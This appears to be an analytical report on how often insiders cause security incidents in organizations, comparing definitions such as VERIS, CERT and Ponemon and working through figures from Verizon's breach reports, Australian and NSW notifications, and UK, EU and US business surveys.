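# How often insiders cause security incidents in organizations, and what the incidents cost

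## What counts as an insider incident

An insider incident is a security incident in which the person responsible already had permission to use the organization's systems or data. Most insiders are employees or contractors. Some steal records or sabotage servers, others send a file to the wrong address, and others have their accounts taken over by criminals. Security firms, regulators, insurers and university researchers publish conflicting figures on how often such incidents happen and what they cost, partly because they count different things as insider incidents.

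Suppose an account manager emails a spreadsheet of customer records to her personal address so she can finish a report at home. She was allowed to open the file, but her employer's rules forbid sending it outside the company. As far as anyone knows, no outsider reads it.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual analysis of incident files from almost a hundred organizations, gives nearly this case as an example of misuse and calls the result a data breach. The Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks*, a survey of 354 organizations, would probably classify her case as *negligent*, because it lists failure to follow the company's policies on confidential information among the causes of negligent incidents. DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, sponsored the survey.

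The same email may be counted as misuse, as negligence, or not at all. It may go uncounted because her employer never notices it, or because the security team decides that nobody without authorization saw the data. Under the Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* (2024), a guideline for the Australian state's agencies, a suspected incident can end as a false positive if further investigation finds that no incident occurred.

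### Kinds of insider

In this report, an insider is a person with authorized access to an organization's systems or data. A malicious insider knowingly misuses that access for gain, revenge, espionage or another harmful end. A negligent insider means no harm but causes an incident through error or carelessness. A compromised insider is a person whose account or credentials an outsider is using, whether or not that person was careless.

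The account manager fits none of these categories well. She broke the rule on purpose, so it wasn't an error, but she wasn't malicious either because she wanted to finish her work. This is called *convenience misuse*, which means knowingly breaching policy to get work done more easily.

Verizon's analysts can classify deliberate rule-breaking without malice because they code cases with VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, a public scheme for describing who did what to which asset. VERIS's *Threat Actions* defines misuse as any use of entrusted resources or privileges contrary to what the organization intended, with or without malice. An error has to be inadvertent, so an analyst may not file a deliberate act as an error merely because it later proved unwise. Analysts record motive in a separate field, and VERIS's *Actor Variables* (2014) lists convenience as an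 option, along with financial gain, grudge and espionage.

A count of "misuse" can include breaches without malicious intent. Convenience was a motive in 60% of the breaches that Verizon placed under Privilege Misuse in 2026, so it would be badly wrong to read that category as a count of thieves and saboteurs. Verizon's analysts also don't always separate misuse from error clearly, since they complain in their chapter on errors about people who cause breaches for expediency or convenience.

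*Full disclosure benchmarking data reveals the human error in privacy incidents*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff, has a separate class for incidents that are intentional but not malicious. A typical case is a health worker who gives a patient's details to a relative without the patient's permission. Most sources on insiders have no such class, so they count people who break rules for convenience as either careless or criminal, depending on who classifies the incident.

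### Three definitions

The sources also disagree about who is an insider. The three definitions that matter most for the figures in later sections come from the VERIS scheme, CERT (a security research division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute), and the Ponemon Institute (a research firm that surveys companies about security costs).

VERIS has the narrowest definition of an insider. Analysts classify the people behind an incident as internal, external or partner actors. Internal actors are employees, independent contractors, interns and other staff. Suppliers, hosting companies and outsourced IT support are partners. Under an explicit VERIS rule, someone who resigned or lost their job before the incident is external. If that person gets in through an account that nobody closed, the analyst still records the *action* as misuse, so the case can raise the count of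 misuse without raising the count of insiders.

According to VERIS's *Threat Actors* (2014), an employee who misconfigures an application is not an actor in the breach if an outsider then exploits the weakness. An employee whose policy violation helped the outsider does count as one. This rule keeps many mistakes out of the count of insider incidents, but the analyst has to judge whether the employee made a mistake or violated policy.

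CERT uses a much broader definition. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) defines an insider as anyone who "has or had authorized access" to critical assets, including former employees, consultants and trusted outside firms. The harm need not involve data, since the guide's scenarios include workplace violence as well as fraud, sabotage and theft of intellectual property. The guide uses "malicious" only for insiders who intend harm. *Understanding Insider Risk*, a CERT presentation (Osterritter, 2022), includes social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) and accidental disclosure in the same scope.

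CERT's researchers have a practical reason for including people who used to have access. They advise organizations on how to run insider-risk programs, and dismissal and resignation top the list of stressors they have recorded in insider cases. A definition that excluded people once they left would be of little use to a company trying to prevent sabotage by someone it has just fired. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, goes further in *Defining Insider Threats* and includes people who have or once had knowledge of an organization's resources, even without access to them.

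The Ponemon Institute counts any insider-related event that diminishes a company's core data, networks or systems. Unlike the other two definitions, its definition also includes attacks by outsiders who steal an employee's credentials, whether or not the employee did anything wrong. Such attacks made up 20% of the incidents in its 2026 study. Including them is defensible in a study of costs, since a company has to investigate and contain a hijacked account much as it would a dishonest employee. But the count is useful for estimating how often *employees* cause harm only if these attacks are excluded.

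*Decoding Insider Threat*, from the security training organization SANS, describes nine scenarios, including an employee who falls for a phishing email and a developer who accidentally leaves a flaw in a website for an attacker to find. It argues that if all nine count as insider threats, the term covers practically every risk an organization faces and stops having any real value. That seems right at least for the developer's flaw. Somebody wrote nearly every vulnerable line of code, so if such mistakes counted, almost no attack would be purely external.

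### Ten incidents, three shares

An invented example shows the effect of these choices. Suppose a company with 2,000 employees records the following ten incidents in a year. "Yes" means that the incident is counted as an insider incident.

| Incident | Data confirmed disclosed? | VERIS | Gardner and colleagues (CERT) | Ponemon Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk mails a salary list to the wrong customer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
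| An account manager mails customer records to her private address | Yes, on Verizon's reading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An engineer copies designs to take to a competitor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A dismissed administrator deletes files through his old account | No | No | Yes | No |
| An employee enters her password on a fake login page, and an outsider reads her mail | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| An outsider steals an employee's password through an unknown server flaw and downloads records | Yes | No | No | Yes |
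| Another outsider does the same and alters payment details | No | No | No | Yes |
| Criminals get in through a network flaw and encrypt files | No | No | No | No |
| Outsiders flood the website with traffic until it fails | No | No | No | No |
| An outsider copies card numbers through a flaw in the web shop | Yes | No | No | No |

Insiders caused 30% of the same company's incidents under VERIS, 50% under CERT's definition and 60% under the Ponemon Institute's, because each defines an insider incident differently.

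The table specifies how passwords were stolen because the CERT classification depends on it. The phished employee counts for CERT because Gardner and colleagues describe the interception of a targeted phishing email as having prevented an inadvertent insider incident. The two passwords that leaked through a server flaw do not count because no insider did anything.

The dismissed administrator is the less certain of the two cases. The Ponemon Institute describes malicious insiders as employees or authorized individuals, and he is no longer either. But the institute gets its data from interviews with security staff, and a respondent might well report the incident anyway, which would raise the last column to 70%.

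### Incidents and breaches

An incident is an event that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. A breach is an incident in which data is confirmed to have reached someone not authorized to have it. Verizon does not count potential exposure as a breach. Four of the ten events above are therefore incidents but not breaches. If the company publishes only its breaches, the insider share under VERIS rises from 30% of ten cases to 50% of six, because outsiders caused most of the excluded cases.

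Definitions differ on whether a lost laptop counts as a data breach. In the worked example in VERIS's *Topic Specific Guidance*, an employee loses an encrypted, password-protected laptop, and the analyst records an internal error with no disclosure of data, which makes it an incident but not a breach. However, the glossary of Gardner and colleagues includes the accidental loss or destruction of personal data in its definition of a data breach, and the Queensland Government's definition includes information that "is lost". Under either definition, losing the same laptop could be a breach if it held personal data.

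The account manager's email is also hard to classify here. Verizon calls such cases breaches, but the only known recipient is an employee with permission to see the data. One could argue that the data left authorized hands when it reached a private mailbox outside the company's control. But a company's privacy officer could reasonably see this as only potential exposure, which Verizon's own definition excludes, and record no breach.

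### Shares and rates

A share is the fraction of all recorded incidents or breaches that insiders caused. A rate is the number of incidents per employee, or per organization, in a year. People often quote a share as though it were a rate, but either can change without the other changing.

Under VERIS, insiders caused three of the invented company's ten incidents. That is a share of 30% and, with 2,000 employees, a rate of 1.5 incidents per 1,000. Suppose that next year the staff behave exactly as before and again cause three incidents, but outsiders attack more often and the total rises to 30. The insider share falls to 10% even though employees are no more careful or honest, while the rate stays at 1.5 per 1,000.

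The internal share of breaches in Verizon's data fell from 18% to 12% between the 2025 and 2026 editions. The percentages alone don't show whether insiders caused fewer breaches or outsiders caused more. To find out, we would need the rate of breaches among people who could have caused one, but case files don't record how many such people there were.

A third measure is the percentage of organizations with at least one insider incident. In the US State of Cybercrime Survey, which CERT helped run, this percentage ranged from 34% to 55% between 2004 and 2017, according to a chart that Osterritter presents. Gardner and colleagues cite a different number from the 2017 survey, in which respondents knew or suspected that insiders were responsible for 20% of electronic crime events. Both numbers can be correct, because the percentage of organizations counts a company with one insider incident the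 same as a company with fifty. Neither number gives the chance that a particular employee will cause an incident.

### Means and medians

The last distinction is between mean and median cost. The mean is the total cost divided by the number of incidents, and the median is the middle value when the incidents are ranked by cost. The two are likely to be far apart for insider incidents, because a misdirected email may take an afternoon to sort out, while a stolen design can lose a company its lead over a competitor.

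If the clerk's email cost the invented company $2,000, the account manager's $4,000 and the engineer's theft $594,000, the mean is $200,000 and the median is $4,000. None of the incidents cost close to the mean, and a manager who used it to predict the cost of another misdirected email like the clerk's would overestimate by a factor of a hundred.

The Ponemon Institute publishes average costs per incident, while Verizon reports the median size of ransom payments, so readers comparing their figures have to check which measure each one uses. The median is a better guide to the cost of a typical incident but a poor guide to the total cost of all incidents. For example, if a company had three incidents with a median cost of $4,000 and a total cost of $600,000, a budget of three times the median would cover only $12,000.

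## Insiders' share of investigated data breaches

Every year, Verizon, a US telecommunications company, collects files on investigated data breaches and counts who was responsible. Insiders caused 12% of the breaches in its 2026 report. Most of these insiders made a mistake. Those who misused their access for gain or to do harm probably caused between 1% and 4% of all breaches.

### How a case becomes a percentage

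Verizon's contributors include incident-response firms, forensic investigators, law enforcement agencies, insurance brokers and reinsurers. The analysts add investigations by Verizon's own staff and breaches that became public. The 2026 edition covers 31,861 incidents from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025, including 22,625 confirmed breaches.

Verizon's investigators record their own cases in VERIS, and some contributors do the same. Others provide files in their own format, which the analysts convert to VERIS. All contributors are told to leave out anything that would identify the people or organizations involved. An incident normally needs at least seven recorded details, such as the type of actor or action, to stay in the dataset, though confirmed breaches can stay in with fewer.

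If a detail of a case is unknown, the analysts leave that case out of any calculation that needs the detail, so each percentage has its own denominator. The chart of who was responsible covers 22,345 breaches, while some charts about insiders cover fewer than 100.

The analysts then sort the cases into *patterns*, or groups of similar incidents, relying heavily on machine-learning models. Insiders dominate three patterns: Miscellaneous Errors, Privilege Misuse, and Lost and Stolen Assets. Outsiders dominate the rest, including System Intrusion, which contains most of the ransomware cases.

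Verizon's collection of cases is very large but is not a random sample, and the company's analysts call it a sample of convenience. Their margin of error for breaches, up to 0.9 percentage points, accounts for chance variation but not for the possibility that some kinds of breach are more likely to reach a contributor than others.

Attacks by outsiders probably do get into the data more easily. Ransomware groups publish their victims' names to pressure them, so anyone can collect the cases. In the 2025 edition, Verizon's analysts reported that attackers' announcements made up 96% of all recorded discovery methods. An insider's mistake, such as mailing a salary list to the wrong customer, produces no such announcement.

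### What the 2026 files contain

Insiders were responsible for 12% of 22,345 breaches, or about 2,700. Verizon's counts by type of breach give a similar total. It lists 1,750 breaches from errors and 766 from privilege misuse, nearly all by insiders. It also lists 88 from lost and stolen devices or documents, and insiders were responsible for 88% of those. These add up to about 2,590 insider breaches, or 11.6% of all breaches.

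Verizon gives two sets of percentages for the same counts. The chapter on misuse puts errors at "nearly 9%" of breaches and misuse at "just under 4%", while the inside cover and executive summary give 8% and 3%. Dividing the counts by all 22,625 breaches gives 7.7% and 3.4%, so the lower pair is right for breaches as a whole. The higher pair fits a denominator of 19,550, the number of breaches in Verizon's chart of specific actions, and was probably calculated that way, although Verizon doesn't explain it.

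The most common errors were misdelivery, misconfiguration and loss. Misdelivery means sending data to the wrong recipient, on paper or electronically. In a typical misconfiguration, someone puts a database on the internet without access controls. Security researchers find most of these databases and try to warn the owner, but Verizon's analysts say they don't know how often someone with bad intentions found the data first.

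Of the 1,757 error incidents in the files, all but seven were confirmed breaches. Employees surely make many mistakes that expose nobody's data, such as deleting the wrong folder, but these rarely reach Verizon. The count therefore covers mistakes serious enough for somebody to report or investigate, and it doesn't measure how careful employees are in general.

### More insider breaches but a smaller share

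The insider share of breaches fell from 18% to 12%, but this may not be good news about employees. The counts in Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) show why the share fell.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All breaches | 12,195 | 22,625 | +86% |
| Breaches by outsiders | 9,754 | about 19,700 | about +102% |
| Breaches by insiders | 2,199 | about 2,700 | about +22% |
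| Breaches from errors | 1,449 | 1,750 | +21% |
| Breaches from misuse | 757 | 766 | +1% |
| Breaches from lost and stolen assets | 122 | 88 | −28% |
| All incidents | 22,052 | 31,861 | +44% |
| Incidents of misuse | 825 | 1,141 | +38% |
| Incidents of lost and stolen assets | 149 | 525 | +252% |

The number of recorded insider breaches rose, but their share fell because the files contained twice as many breaches by outsiders as the year before. If the number of outsider breaches had stayed at 9,754, the insider share would have risen to about 22%.

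Part of the growth in breaches by outsiders came from how Verizon gathers cases. For the 2025 edition, Verizon's analysts used only a sample of the available ransomware cases, because the full set would have overwhelmed the other cases. For the 2026 edition, Verizon added contributors and expanded its capacity to collect cases in bulk from ransomware groups and from large extortion and espionage campaigns.

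Ransomware alone doesn't account for the change. It was present in 44% of breaches in the 2025 edition and 48% in the 2026 edition. If we assume that outsiders were behind all of those cases and remove them, the insider share still falls from about 33% to 23%. Other breaches by outsiders in the files must also have grown faster than breaches by insiders.

Some of the ransomware victims may not exist. Verizon's analysts compared ransomware groups' published victim lists with payments into the groups' cryptocurrency wallets. For the median group, only about 9% of the listed victims had paid. The analysts had expected more, and they suspect that the groups invent some victims and reuse old ones to look more successful. Any invented victims in the dataset would lower the insider share.

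The fall also nearly disappears if we count incidents instead of breaches. The three patterns that insiders dominate made up 19.1% of breaches in the 2025 edition and 11.5% in the 2026 edition. They made up 11.1% and 10.7% of all incidents in the same editions. These figures include some cases caused by thieves and business partners, but they approximate insiders' share closely enough for this comparison.

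Incidents involving lost devices, for example, more than tripled, yet confirmed breaches fell because victims confirmed a disclosure in only 17% of cases, down from 82% the year before. Verizon's analysts suggest that many organizations couldn't tell whether anyone had looked at the data. The fall in confirmed breaches therefore doesn't necessarily mean that employees lost fewer laptops with readable data.

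Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, errors fell from 25% of breaches to 12%, and misuse fell from 8% to 6%. Unlike in the following year, the number of error breaches fell as well as their share. Verizon's analysts thought the likely reason was a change in the partners contributing cases, "and not a miraculous lack of people making mistakes". Elsewhere in the same edition, they attributed insiders' smaller share to an increase in almost everything else. Both explanations can be true, and neither requires employees to have become more careful.

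The analysts repeat the caveat for misuse in the 2026 edition. They attribute part of its decline as a share of breaches to changes in who contributes data and in how well contributors detect and report malicious insiders. This makes the series an unreliable guide to trends. If the arrival or departure of a few contributors can halve the share of errors in a year, a real change in employees' behavior would have to be very large for us to recognize it. The 22% rise in insider breaches likewise does not show that employees became less reliable.

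### Motives in misuse breaches

Some of the 766 misuse breaches were not malicious. In the 2026 edition, convenience was a motive in 60% of misuse breaches, financial gain in 33%, espionage in 4%, a grudge in 4% and fun in 2%. The percentages can total more than 100% because one breach can have several motives.

Verizon doesn't report the number of cases behind these percentages, but it is probably far below 766. The chart of insiders' job roles in the same chapter covers only 89 breaches, and the chart of motives in the 2025 edition covered 103 of 757. If the 2026 figures also rest on about a hundred cases, then "60%" means about 60 breaches, and chance alone could move the percentage by ten points either way.

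Missing motives are a bigger concern than random error, because nobody knows whether the breaches with a recorded motive resemble those without one. For example, a company that sues a former employee for taking designs to a competitor will have a good idea of his motive, while a company that finds an unexplained download may never learn the reason for it.

The sudden change in motives is another reason for caution. In the 2025 edition, convenience was a motive in just 2% of misuse breaches, and financial gain in 89%. Within a year, convenience rose and financial gain fell by almost the same amount. A new contributor that records policy violations, or an old one that started to do so, seems a likelier explanation than a real change in insiders' behavior. Verizon's analysts note the increase in convenience and say they will watch whether it becomes a trend.

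Verizon separately analyzed data from companies that sell data loss prevention software, which monitors where employees send files. The data include almost 4.3 million events in which employees sent data to untrusted destinations without malicious intent. Verizon doesn't count these events as breaches, but if a contributor submitted even a hundred of them as confirmed cases, convenience would become the leading motive for misuse in Verizon's report.

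With these warnings, we can estimate the share of breaches caused by insiders who wanted gain or harm:

- If the 2026 motives hold for all misuse breaches, about 40% of the 766 had some motive other than convenience. That is about 306 breaches, or 1.4% of the total.
- If the 2025 motives are closer to the truth, the proportion is 98%. That is about 751 breaches, or 3.3% of the total.
- Of the roughly 2,700 insider breaches, about 850 remain after subtracting errors and lost devices. If every one of those was malicious, the share would be 3.8%.

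A range of 1% to 4% is about as precise as these files allow. The same calculation for the 2025 edition gives about 5.5%, since insiders caused 90% of its 757 misuse breaches and few acted for convenience. Most of the difference between the editions comes from the larger total and the change in recorded motives, so it isn't evidence that malice became rarer.

The estimate also leaves out malicious insiders who never cause a confirmed breach. Verizon's analysts estimate that North Korean IT workers have used about 15,000 stolen identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies. Each worker uses three to five identities at a time, which would mean a few thousand workers. Most of the known activity was aimed at collecting salaries for the North Korean government. Their employers have given access to people they would never knowingly have hired, but this counts as a breach only if the worker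 discloses data to someone without authorization.

### The "human element"

Verizon also reports in the 2026 edition that the human element was present in 62% of breaches. This figure is five times the insider share, and it does not measure the share of breaches that employees cause.

Verizon's 62% is the share of breaches that involved the human element. Its analysts count a breach in this category if a person had to do something unintentionally for it to progress, such as click on a link or answer a call. They contrast these breaches with fully automated attacks. The components they list are social engineering, abuse of stolen credentials, errors, and malware that somebody had to open or download. They don't list misuse, so the 62% includes breaches in which an employee fell for a phishing email but not those in which an employee deliberately sold customer records.

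VERIS also classifies the two employees differently. The one who sells the records is the actor, while the one who falls for the phishing email is an *asset*, in the category Person, because the outsider attacked her much as he might attack a server. Even if every insider breach in the 2026 edition also counted under the human element, breaches by outsiders would make up about 50 of its 62 percentage points.

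The two measures don't rise and fall together across industries either:

| Industry (2026 edition) | Breaches | Insider share | Human element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 1,252 | 22% | 68% |
| Finance and insurance | 1,300 | 12% | 65% |
| Manufacturing | 2,713 | 5% | 56% |
| Healthcare | 1,438 | 19% | 54% |

Of the four industries, healthcare has the lowest share of breaches involving a human element, but its insider share is almost four times that of manufacturing. This is partly because healthcare staff make many recorded errors, while manufacturers suffer mostly from intrusions, social engineering and attacks on web applications. Verizon's analysts warn that differences in reporting rules can also affect comparisons between industries, so the higher insider share doesn't necessarily mean that healthcare workers are more careless than manufacturing workers.

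The human element figure can also change because of how analysts classify attacks by outsiders. Verizon's analysts once classified some ransomware cases as extortion, which VERIS treats as social engineering, so the cases counted under the human element. When the analysts moved them back to ransomware, the figure for the 2024 edition fell, even though employees had not done anything differently. The analysts also don't read much into the increase from 60% to 62% between the 2025 and 2026 editions because it is so small.

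### A survey with far more malice

In a 2025 survey by Forrester, a research and advisory firm, 22% of breaches were internal, and nearly half of those were malicious. That would make malicious insiders responsible for about 10% of all breaches, at least two and a half times the highest estimate from Verizon's 2026 files.

The two sources differ much less on insiders as a whole. Forrester's 22% is close to the 18% in Verizon's 2025 edition, and it matches the share the 2026 edition would have shown if the number of breaches by outsiders hadn't doubled. A survey also doesn't include thousands of cases from ransomware groups' victim lists, so we should expect insiders' share to be larger in a survey.

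The disagreement about intent is harder to explain. Some respondents may have called an employee malicious for deliberately breaking a rule, even if she only wanted to work from home. That can't fully explain the disagreement, because even if we counted every misuse breach in Verizon's 2026 edition as malicious, only about 29% of insider breaches would be malicious, well short of half.

The remaining difference may come from how errors are counted. Breach disclosure laws bring many misdirected letters and exposed databases into the public record, where Verizon's analysts can find them. A respondent recalling the past year may not think of a misaddressed email as a breach. If respondents left out enough of these mistakes, the malicious share would rise to nearly half even if the number of thefts stayed the same.

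## What regulators and national statistics record

Australian organizations reported 194 data breaches from human error and 34 from rogue employees in the second half of 2025, or almost six mistakes for every deliberate act by an insider. Most statistical offices, however, combine mistakes with deliberate acts or ask about only one of them.

Official figures come from breach notifications and surveys. The law requires organizations to notify a regulator of serious breaches, and the regulator counts the reports. For surveys, a government department or statistical office asks a sample of organizations whether they had an incident. Only a survey can show what fraction of organizations had an insider incident, because organizations with nothing to report don't contact the regulator.

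### What an Australian organization has to report

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) has run Australia's mandatory data breach notification scheme since 2018. Businesses and federal agencies covered by the Privacy Act must report any breach likely to cause serious harm to the people affected, according to the OAIC's *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025*. The OAIC received 1,205 notifications in 2025, 8% more than in 2024.

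Because the harm must fall on individuals, many insider incidents don't have to be reported. Suppose the invented company with ten incidents were Australian. Its clerk exposed her colleagues' pay by mailing a salary list to the wrong customer, so the company might well have to report her mistake. The engineer who copied designs for a competitor did far more damage, but he harmed the company, so it wouldn't have to report the incident unless the files also contained personal data. It probably wouldn't have to report the account manager's email to her private address either, since nobody is likely to suffer serious harm if only she reads it.

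Fairly small breaches can still be notifiable. The OAIC's *Notifiable data breaches report January to June 2024* shows that 63% of breaches affected 100 people or fewer.

The organization that reports a breach also names its cause. The OAIC's *Key statistics* gives the sources of breaches "as identified by notifying entities". It puts rogue employees under malicious or criminal attacks, along with phishing, ransomware and stolen paperwork. If a breach has several possible causes, it counts only the dominant or most likely one. When an employee leaves a database open and an outsider copies it, the company could reasonably report either human error or hacking.

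None of the main categories fits misuse for convenience, such as the account manager's email. The regulator describes malicious attacks as deliberate attempts to exploit weaknesses "for financial or other gain", but she wasn't seeking gain. Employers choose the label, so they probably reported some of these cases among the 194 errors and others among the 34 rogue employee cases.

### Errors and rogue employees side by side

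*Data Breach Notifications Hit Record Highs*, an article in the Australian trade publication IDM, breaks down 670 notifications from July to December 2025. Organizations attributed 194 (29%) to human error and 34 (5%) to a rogue employee or insider threat. Another 253 were cyber incidents, and 88 involved social engineering or impersonation.

Together, these insiders caused 34% of the notified breaches, almost three times the insider share in Verizon's 2026 report. The difference may come from which breaches each source counts rather than from how Australian employees behave. Verizon's data include thousands of victims named by ransomware groups, while the Australian count includes only breaches that organizations reported themselves. Many of those are ordinary mistakes, such as emails sent to the wrong recipient, which accounted for 38% of the breaches from human error in the first half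 of 2024.

The ratio is sensitive to chance because it depends on only 34 cases involving rogue employees. Even if the underlying risk stayed the same, another half-year could easily bring 25 or 45 such cases, which would put the ratio anywhere from about 4 to 8. The way incidents are classified could change the ratio about as much. If employers had called ten of the errors deliberate, it would be 4.2 to 1. If ten of the rogue employees had only broken a rule for convenience and we left them out, it would be 8.1 to 1.

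The share of breaches caused by human error has varied much more than the number of such breaches. It rose from 29% in the second half of 2024 to 37% in the first half of 2025, which the OAIC's *Latest notifiable data breach statistics for January to June 2025* called a significant increase, and then returned to 29% in the second half of 2025. The counts for the three periods were about 170, 193 and 194. The share fell in late 2025 because total notifications rose from 532 to 670 while the number caused by human error barely changed.

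The OAIC's percentages also leave out some notifications. The 193 errors were 36% of all 532 notifications, not 37%. The difference is probably because the OAIC's charts of causes exclude breaches with an unknown or "other" source, a rule given in its *Notifiable data breaches report July to December 2024* (2025). The OAIC also revises its totals, and changed its count for the first half of 2024 from 527 notifications to 518. Neither adjustment changes the ratio much.

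The UK Information Commissioner and the US health department also collect breach notifications, but under different laws, so Australia's ratio of six to one may not hold in either country.

### Public bodies report mostly mistakes

At public bodies in New South Wales, the share of breaches caused by human error was about three times as high as in Australia's national scheme. These bodies report to the state's own Information and Privacy Commission (IPC NSW), which received 87 notifications in the same six months of 2025. According to IPC NSW's *MNDB Scheme Data Snapshot* (2026), human error caused 87% of the breaches at government agencies, 95% at local councils and 50% at universities, although the universities reported only four. That works out at about 76 of the 87 breaches.

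This could mean that public servants make more mistakes, but the share can also be high because other kinds of breach are less common. Agencies and councils send a lot of correspondence about named people, some of which is likely to go astray. They may also suffer fewer successful attacks than businesses, or notice fewer of them.

The commission's summary doesn't give a separate figure for rogue employees. If each breach had a single cause, subtracting the errors leaves at most 11 that rogue employees could have caused, or about one for every seven errors. However, the commission notes that percentages in some of its charts can total more than 100%, so some breaches may be counted under more than one cause.

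### A UK survey that combines accident and intent

The best recent survey of a whole country's organizations is the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office hired the research firm Ipsos to contact a random sample by telephone and online. Between August and December 2025, 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities answered. Ipsos also surveyed 577 schools, colleges and universities, whose results appear separately. The sample leaves out sole traders, businesses with no IT or online presence, and public bodies other than educational institutions.

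The survey counts incidents even if they caused no harm. Interviewers ask which kinds of incident the organization experienced over the previous year. Respondents choose from a list, so they decide what caused each incident. The option for insiders is "Unauthorised accessing of files or networks by staff, even if accidental".

| Organizations | Had unauthorized access by staff |
|---|---|
| All businesses | 1% |
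| Medium businesses (50 to 249 employees) | 3% |
| Large businesses (250 or more employees) | 6% |
| All charities | 1% |
| High-income charities (£500,000 or more a year) | 4% |

These are percentages of all organizations, including the 57% of businesses that reported no breach or attack. Among businesses that did report one, 2% had unauthorized access by staff, while 88% had received phishing attacks. Fewer than 0.5% of affected businesses named access by staff as their most disruptive incident.

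The words "even if accidental" make it impossible to calculate a ratio of mistakes to deliberate acts. An employee who opens the wrong folder is counted the same way as one who breaks into the payroll system. The later questions about crime are meant to exclude accidents, according to DSIT's technical report, but those on unauthorized access cover staff and outsiders together, so they don't isolate deliberate acts by staff either.

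The word "unauthorised" is a bigger problem for counting insider incidents. The clerk was allowed to open the salary list and the engineer was allowed to open the designs, so a respondent who took the question literally would leave out both cases. They might report such cases under "any other types" of breach, which 2% of businesses reported, but nobody can tell how many of those breaches involved insiders.

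The 1% figure is therefore probably well below the share of businesses that had an insider incident. Respondents also can't report incidents they never noticed. DSIT's researchers add that organizations may give answers that make them look good, and that those with serious incidents may be less willing to take part, though the researchers have no direct evidence of either.

The figure for large businesses may be higher partly because they have more employees who could open the wrong file and often have better monitoring. It is also a rough estimate, since only 155 took part. With a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error would run from about 2% to 10%.

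### Unintentional disclosure in the European Union

A survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, covers insider incidents more directly. The 2024 survey asked enterprises with at least ten employees and self-employed persons about incidents in 2023. According to the text that EU Reporter republished, employees unintentionally disclosed confidential data at 1.2% of enterprises, while 18% of enterprises lost the use of some computer service because hardware or software failed.

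The percentage is close to the British one, but Eurostat asks about disclosure, which includes the clerk's misdirected salary list and doesn't require unauthorized access. Unlike under the Australian scheme, enterprises also don't need to judge whether anyone is likely to suffer serious harm.

Deliberate disclosures by employees are harder to find in the results because Eurostat groups them with outside attacks, in a category that covers "intrusion, pharming, phishing attack, intentional actions by own employees" (pharming redirects people to a fake website). A company would therefore give the same answer whether an engineer sold its designs or an outsider stole them through a fake login page.

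Cyprus Shipping News' *22% of EU enterprises had ICT security incidents* reports that, in an earlier round of the survey, 1.0% of enterprises had an unintentional disclosure by employees and 1.1% had a disclosure in the combined category. If employees had caused every disclosure in the combined category, deliberate and unintentional disclosures by employees would be about equally common, but this is very unlikely because phishing alone is so widespread. If employees were responsible at one in ten of the enterprises in that category, unintentional disclosures would be about nine times as common as deliberate ones.

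National statistics offices can lose even more detail when they publish their results. Ireland's Central Statistics Office reports that 1.5% of enterprises had confidential data disclosed in 2024. That figure combines accidents, deliberate acts and attacks, so readers can't use it to separate employee carelessness from hacking.

### What American businesses reported in 2005

Two decades ago, the US Bureau of Justice Statistics asked in much more detail who was behind computer crimes against businesses. It drew random samples from separate groups of businesses with similar industry, risk and size. Of the 35,596 businesses sampled, only 8,079 (23%) replied. Rantala (2008) warned in *Cybercrime against Businesses, 2005* that this response rate was too low for national estimates, so the results describe only the businesses that answered.

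The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *2005 National Computer Security Survey* defined an insider as "someone currently (or formerly) working for this company", including contractors and vendors. A dismissed administrator who deletes files through his old account would count under this definition but not under Verizon's rules.

For each type of crime, businesses said whether they had detected it and whom they suspected. The last column below shows the share of businesses that suspected an insider, out of all that answered the question about that crime, including those that had detected nothing.

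| Crime | Detected by | Insider suspected, among victims with information | Insider suspected, among all businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embezzlement | 3% | 93% | 2.6% |
| Theft of intellectual property | 3% | 84% | 2.3% |
| Fraud | 5% | 52% | 2.1% |
| Theft of personal or financial data | 3% | 68% | 1.7% |
| Vandalism or sabotage | 5% | 42% | 1.4% |
| Any cyber theft (the first four rows) | 11% | 74% | 7.0% |

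About 7% of the American businesses surveyed suspected an insider of at least one theft. The true percentage could be higher, because some victims did not know who was responsible. The British figure of 1% is much lower, partly because the questions differ and the American respondents tended to be larger. Almost a quarter of the American respondents had 1,000 or more employees, whereas DSIT weights its results to match a population in which 81% of businesses have fewer than ten. In the American survey, 20% of businesses with 1,000 or more employees detected a cyber theft, compared with 8% of those with fewer than 25.

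The American survey doesn't provide a ratio either, because it covered crimes and not mistakes. It may still have counted some mistakes, because its question on computer viruses concerned the person who "sent or created" the virus. A quarter of victims with information named an insider, and those insiders could include employees who unknowingly forwarded an infected attachment. Rantala's overall figure, that 40% of victims with information suspected an insider of some incident, is therefore a poor measure of malice.

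The survey also found that, among businesses that said where they had reported an incident, 72% of embezzlement victims went to law enforcement, but only 27% of intellectual property theft victims did. Most thefts like the engineer's would therefore be missing from police statistics.

### Ratios from official sources

The table below puts these sources together. Percentages are shares of all organizations surveyed, including those with no incident.

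| Source | What was counted | Negligent | Malicious | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, Australia, July–December 2025 | Notifications | 194 | 34 | 5.7 to 1 |
| IPC NSW, July–December 2025 | Notifications from public bodies | About 76 | At most 11, if each breach had one cause | At least 7 to 1 |
| Cyprus Shipping News, EU, earlier round | Enterprises with a disclosure | 1.0% | At most 1.1%, including outside attacks | At least 0.9 to 1 |
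| DSIT, UK, 2025 | Businesses with unauthorized access by staff | 1%, combined with malicious | 1%, combined with negligent | None |
| Central Statistics Office, Ireland, 2024 | Enterprises with a disclosure | 1.5%, combined with malicious and outside attacks | Same 1.5% | None |
| Rantala, US, 2005 | Businesses suspecting an insider of theft | Not asked | 7.0% | None |

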